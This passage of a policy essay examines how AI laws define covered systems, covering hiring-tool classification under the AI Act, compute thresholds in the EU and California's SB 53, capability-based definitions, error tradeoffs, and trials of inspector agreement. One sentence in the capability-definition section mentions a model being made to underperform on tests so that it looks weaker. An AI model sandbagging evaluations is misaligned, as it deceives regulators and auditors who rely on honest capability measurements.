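The tool is still high-risk because it scores applications. The redraft matters more for the version that writes summaries containing the line "relevant experience: 6 years". An inspector no longer has to decide whether the figure is arithmetic or an assessment of the candidate. The software calculates it, so the tool is high-risk if users can sort by it. The vendor could replace the sorting function with an "export to spreadsheet" button, which would change the classification without helping applicants.

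Legislators should keep the present definition of "deployer", because the redraft adds little. The employer approved the tool and rejected the applicants in its own name, so it is the deployer under either wording. If the employer had instead paid an agency to approve the tool and send the emails, but told the agency to reject everyone below 70 points, the present wording would work better because an inspector could still look at who had authority over the tool's use.

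For the retraining, an inspector could use the earlier comparison, in which the new version shortlisted 12 of the 200 women instead of 19. At least seven women lost a place and at least seven men gained one, so the result changed for at least 14 of the 400 applicants, or 3.5%. The actual share could be under the 5% line. But the selection rate for women fell by 3.5 percentage points, so the retraining is a substantial modification under the other half of the test. If the new version had shortlisted 17 women, the rate would have fallen by only one point, and the retraining would not have met that half of the test.

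An inspector can reach those answers without judging what "affects compliance", but only if the employer has kept the old model. The answers also depend on the numbers chosen, and the retraining would have passed under a 4-point limit.

The employer clearly fails the redrafted oversight test, because nobody opened 360 of the files. It could meet that requirement by having the recruiter open each file for a second, so the redraft also requires a test with planted errors. Reading those 360 files at two minutes each would take 12 hours. Reading a random sample might protect applicants nearly as well in much less time, but the employer would still fail.

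### The compute thresholds

Legislators have already tried one definition of this kind, which identifies the most advanced AI models by their training compute. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations counts as having "high-impact capabilities" and posing systemic risk, unless its provider can show otherwise. The provider must then assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI safety, defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning.

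The case for such a line is mostly practical. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that only a few companies can afford training runs on that scale, so smaller developers avoid the burden. A regulator can also apply the line before training begins, when nobody can yet test what the model does.

An inspector can estimate the figure in two ways. One uses the hardware. Suppose a developer ran 10,000 chips for 90 days, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second and working at 40% of that capacity on average. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds:

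10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations

The other way uses the model's design. For a common type of language model, training takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token, or piece of text, in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 26 trillion tokens gives:

6 × 200 billion × 26 trillion ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations

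The model is above the EU's threshold and below California's. If the two estimates had differed by a factor of five, the inspector would have had good reason to ask about missing runs or an incorrect chip count.

The inspector needs the developer's records for either calculation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says that those who operate or monitor the computing facilities may be able to check the figure independently. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that existing regimes rely on developers' own figures and have no independent technical way to verify them. So training compute is observable mainly to the company that owns or rents the chips.

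Outsiders' estimates of training compute can be far off. In comments on backslashN's Shortform (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, one user who tracks the industry had estimated that the initial training of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models used about 50,000 H100 chips' worth of compute. The user cut that guess to about 25,000 after Anthropic published new information in December 2026.

### Advanced models below the line

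That information also raised doubts about the threshold's accuracy. Anthropic co-founder and chief architect Sam McCandlish said on X that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, often far fewer, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). Some of those models had advanced the frontier of what AI can do. The count includes the later stages of training as well as the first, according to backslashN.

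A model could therefore advance the frontier without being a "frontier model" under California's definition. The law could still cover Anthropic, because "most" allows for some larger models above the threshold, and one such model is enough to make a company a frontier developer. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would also still exceed the EU's threshold. But an inspector could calculate every figure correctly and still exclude some models that California's definition was meant to include.

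A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated mainly because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. If efficiency tripled each year, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations in one year would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later. The largest training runs have also been growing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* puts their doubling time at about six months, which makes them 16 times larger after two years. A fixed threshold can therefore cover more and more models that are no longer exceptional, while missing new ones that are just as capable but needed fewer operations.

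A developer can also stay under the training compute threshold on purpose. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites four techniques for this: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing components of existing models, expanding an existing model, and using more computing power when the model answers questions. None of the regimes the paper compares imposes a duty based on the computing power used for answers. A model that works on each problem for ten minutes may be far more capable than its training compute suggests.

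Experts also disagree about where to set the threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares proposals for international agreements on AI, four of which would prohibit training above a specified amount of compute. Those limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a factor of 1,000. Counting operations more accurately wouldn't help anyone choose between them.

The alternative is to define frontier AI directly by its capabilities. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines it as general-purpose models and systems whose performance is at most a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of capability benchmarks. That definition would include an efficient model that performed well enough, however little compute was used to train it. But an inspector would have to choose the benchmarks, find out what the best model scored a year ago and test the new model properly. A developer could also have its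 model underperform on the tests to make it look weaker. The paper acknowledges that regulations more commonly use thresholds for computing power, revenue or spending.

### Counting the errors

A more precise definition can help inspectors agree but also make the law easier for companies to avoid. Suppose, with invented figures, that a law should cover 200 of 1,000 systems. Under a vague test, inspectors miss 60 of those and wrongly include 120 others. Under a precise test, they miss 80 and wrongly include 16. Companies then redesign half of the 120 systems that the precise test correctly caught, so that those systems fall outside it but remain just as risky.

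| | Vague test | Precise test | Precise test after redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly covered | 140 | 120 | 60 |
| Missed | 60 | 80 | 140 |
| Wrongly covered | 120 | 16 | 16 |
| Total errors | 180 | 96 | 156 |
| Share of the 200 covered | 70% | 60% | 30% |

The precise test makes fewer total errors even after the redesign, but missing a system has different consequences from wrongly covering one. The vendor of a wrongly covered hiring tool pays for an unnecessary assessment, while missing a tool may leave thousands of applicants without protection.

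Before the redesign, the precise test has 20 more misses than the vague test and 104 fewer wrong inclusions, so the vague test is better only if a miss is more than 5.2 times as bad as a wrong inclusion (104 / 20). After the redesign, the precise test has 80 more misses and still has 104 fewer wrong inclusions, so the vague test is better if a miss is more than 1.3 times as bad (104 / 80). Most people who want a law on hiring software would probably say that a miss is more than 1.3 times as bad.

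The comparison makes the precise test look a little worse than it is. Some redesigns make a product safer, and a vendor that stops ranking people to escape the definition has done roughly what the legislators wanted. Companies also find ways around vague tests, as many New York employers seem to have done by pointing to the people involved in their decisions. The vague test's 60 misses may also depend on the inspector, so two similar vendors could get different results.

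### Making a precise test harder to escape

Legislators could set a low threshold and let companies try to prove that their systems don't belong. Suppose the precise test, with a lower threshold, covers 160 of the 200 target systems and wrongly includes 100 others. If companies then win exemptions for 80 of those 100, and wrongly win them for 10 of the 160, the law misses 50 systems and wrongly covers 20. That makes 70 errors, compared with 96 for the original precise test.

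A presumption also moves the burden of proof from the authority to the company, which has the records. A vendor of software that sorts applicants, for example, would have to show that the sorting doesn't matter. An understaffed authority might accept weak rebuttals. The law can reduce this risk by limiting the grounds for rebuttal and requiring the authority to publish its reasons, so that a company can't win with an argument the authority has already rejected.

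A definition with several indicators is harder to escape if meeting any one of them is enough. Suppose a compute threshold covers 60% of the models that matter and a user-count threshold covers 50%, independently of each other. A law that applies to models over either threshold covers 80% of them, while one that requires both covers only 30%. Developers can also avoid the second law by staying under just one threshold.

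The AI Act already combines these approaches for general-purpose models. A provider whose model was trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations can argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold using criteria such as benchmark results and the number of business users. This should handle efficient models better than a compute threshold alone, though designation brings back some of the judgment that the threshold was meant to remove. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* also advises against using training compute alone, and concludes that it may work best as an easy first filter for developers that deserve a closer look.

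Another possible indicator is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on it. Loss tracks capability more closely than an operation count does, because it reflects better algorithms as well as more computing power. But Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss doesn't depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A limit based on loss alone would miss whatever a model gained there. To measure loss, an inspector would need the developer's unreleased base model and a fixed set of text that the developer hadn't used in training.

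Binding examples would suit the common cases. The Commission's examples of high-risk systems are useful, but they are in non-binding draft guidelines. If an annex to the Act said that software which calculates a candidate's relevant experience is evaluating the candidate, two inspectors would have to agree about the hiring tool's summaries. Legislators could keep the broad wording for products nobody foresaw, which fits Kaplow's point about frequency. A vendor could still design its product to differ slightly from every example, so the annex should also give the reason for each one, which inspectors could then apply to similar products.

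Examples and numbers go out of date, so they need a date for revision. The AI Act lets the Commission change the 10²⁵ threshold through secondary legislation, without reopening the whole Act. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. Anthropic's figures are an obvious place for the department to start. If efficiency tripled every year, a threshold that took two years to change would be off by a factor of nine. Frequent changes also cause problems, because a developer may plan a training run under one definition and finish it under another.

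### Trying a definition on inspectors first

Legislators usually find out whether inspectors can apply a definition only after companies have spent money to comply with it. They could test the definition beforehand by giving several inspectors the same case files and comparing their answers.

England's hospital regulator, the Care Quality Commission, allowed a similar test in 2014 while piloting a new inspection system. Boyd, Addicott and colleagues (2016), in *Are inspectors’ assessments reliable?*, sent 10 short descriptions of hospital services to people who had just taken part in inspections. The 286 who completed the task put each description into one of five categories, such as safety or leadership, and rated it on a four-point scale from "inadequate" to "outstanding".

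| | Inspectors alone | Simulated groups of five |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on category | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Agreement on rating | 0.79 | 0.85 |

The figures are Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement. Inspectors agreed fairly well on how good a service was, but much less on which category it belonged to. The system's designers might have expected the opposite, since "good" sounds more subjective than "safety".

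The results for single cases are even more useful for drafting a definition. Agreement on category was 0.94 for one description and 0.07, barely better than chance, for another. For one service, 51% of the inspectors chose "requires improvement" and 48% chose "good". A drafter who saw that split could ask both groups for their reasons and rewrite the boundary between the two ratings. Professional background explained little of the disagreement, and more inspection experience sometimes went with less agreement, so hiring more experienced inspectors wouldn't have fixed the problem.

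For the AI Act, the Commission could recruit 40 inspectors from national authorities and give each of them the same 60 case files on real or realistic systems. Half the inspectors would use the current wording and half would use a redraft. At 20 minutes a file, the work would take each inspector about 20 hours. The Commission could then compare kappa for the two wordings and see which files inspectors disagreed on.

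It should also settle in advance which of the 60 systems the law ought to cover, because inspectors can agree on a wrong answer. Legislators may find this uncomfortable, since vague wording sometimes lets them avoid arguing about which systems to cover. A third group, of engineers and lawyers, could then try to redesign the covered systems so that the redrafted definition no longer covers them. If half of them fell outside the definition but were no safer, legislators would learn about the 140 misses before the law took effect.

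Regulators have some reasons to avoid such studies. When Braithwaite and Braithwaite wrote, they knew of almost no agreement data for inspectors outside nursing homes, and one explanation they gave was that agencies feared defence lawyers would use evidence of arbitrary decisions. A trial before adoption reduces that problem because nobody has yet been fined under the new wording. The inspection profession has also come to favour such checks. NARA's *Understanding and Achieving Strong Interrater Reliability*, a white paper from an association of care regulators, recommends them as part of quality assurance.

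In the Australian study, inspectors disagreed as often because they had collected different information as because they had interpreted the standards differently. A trial using case files can't detect the first kind of disagreement, because everyone sees the same information. A second stage should therefore send pairs of inspectors separately to a few vendors and employers, where they would have to ask for the logs, the old model and the change plan themselves.

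The planned guidelines on substantial modification would be a good place to start. The Commission could include the employer's retraining in the case files twice, once with a copy of the old model and once without, to find out how much of the disagreement comes from the definition and how much from the missing evidence.
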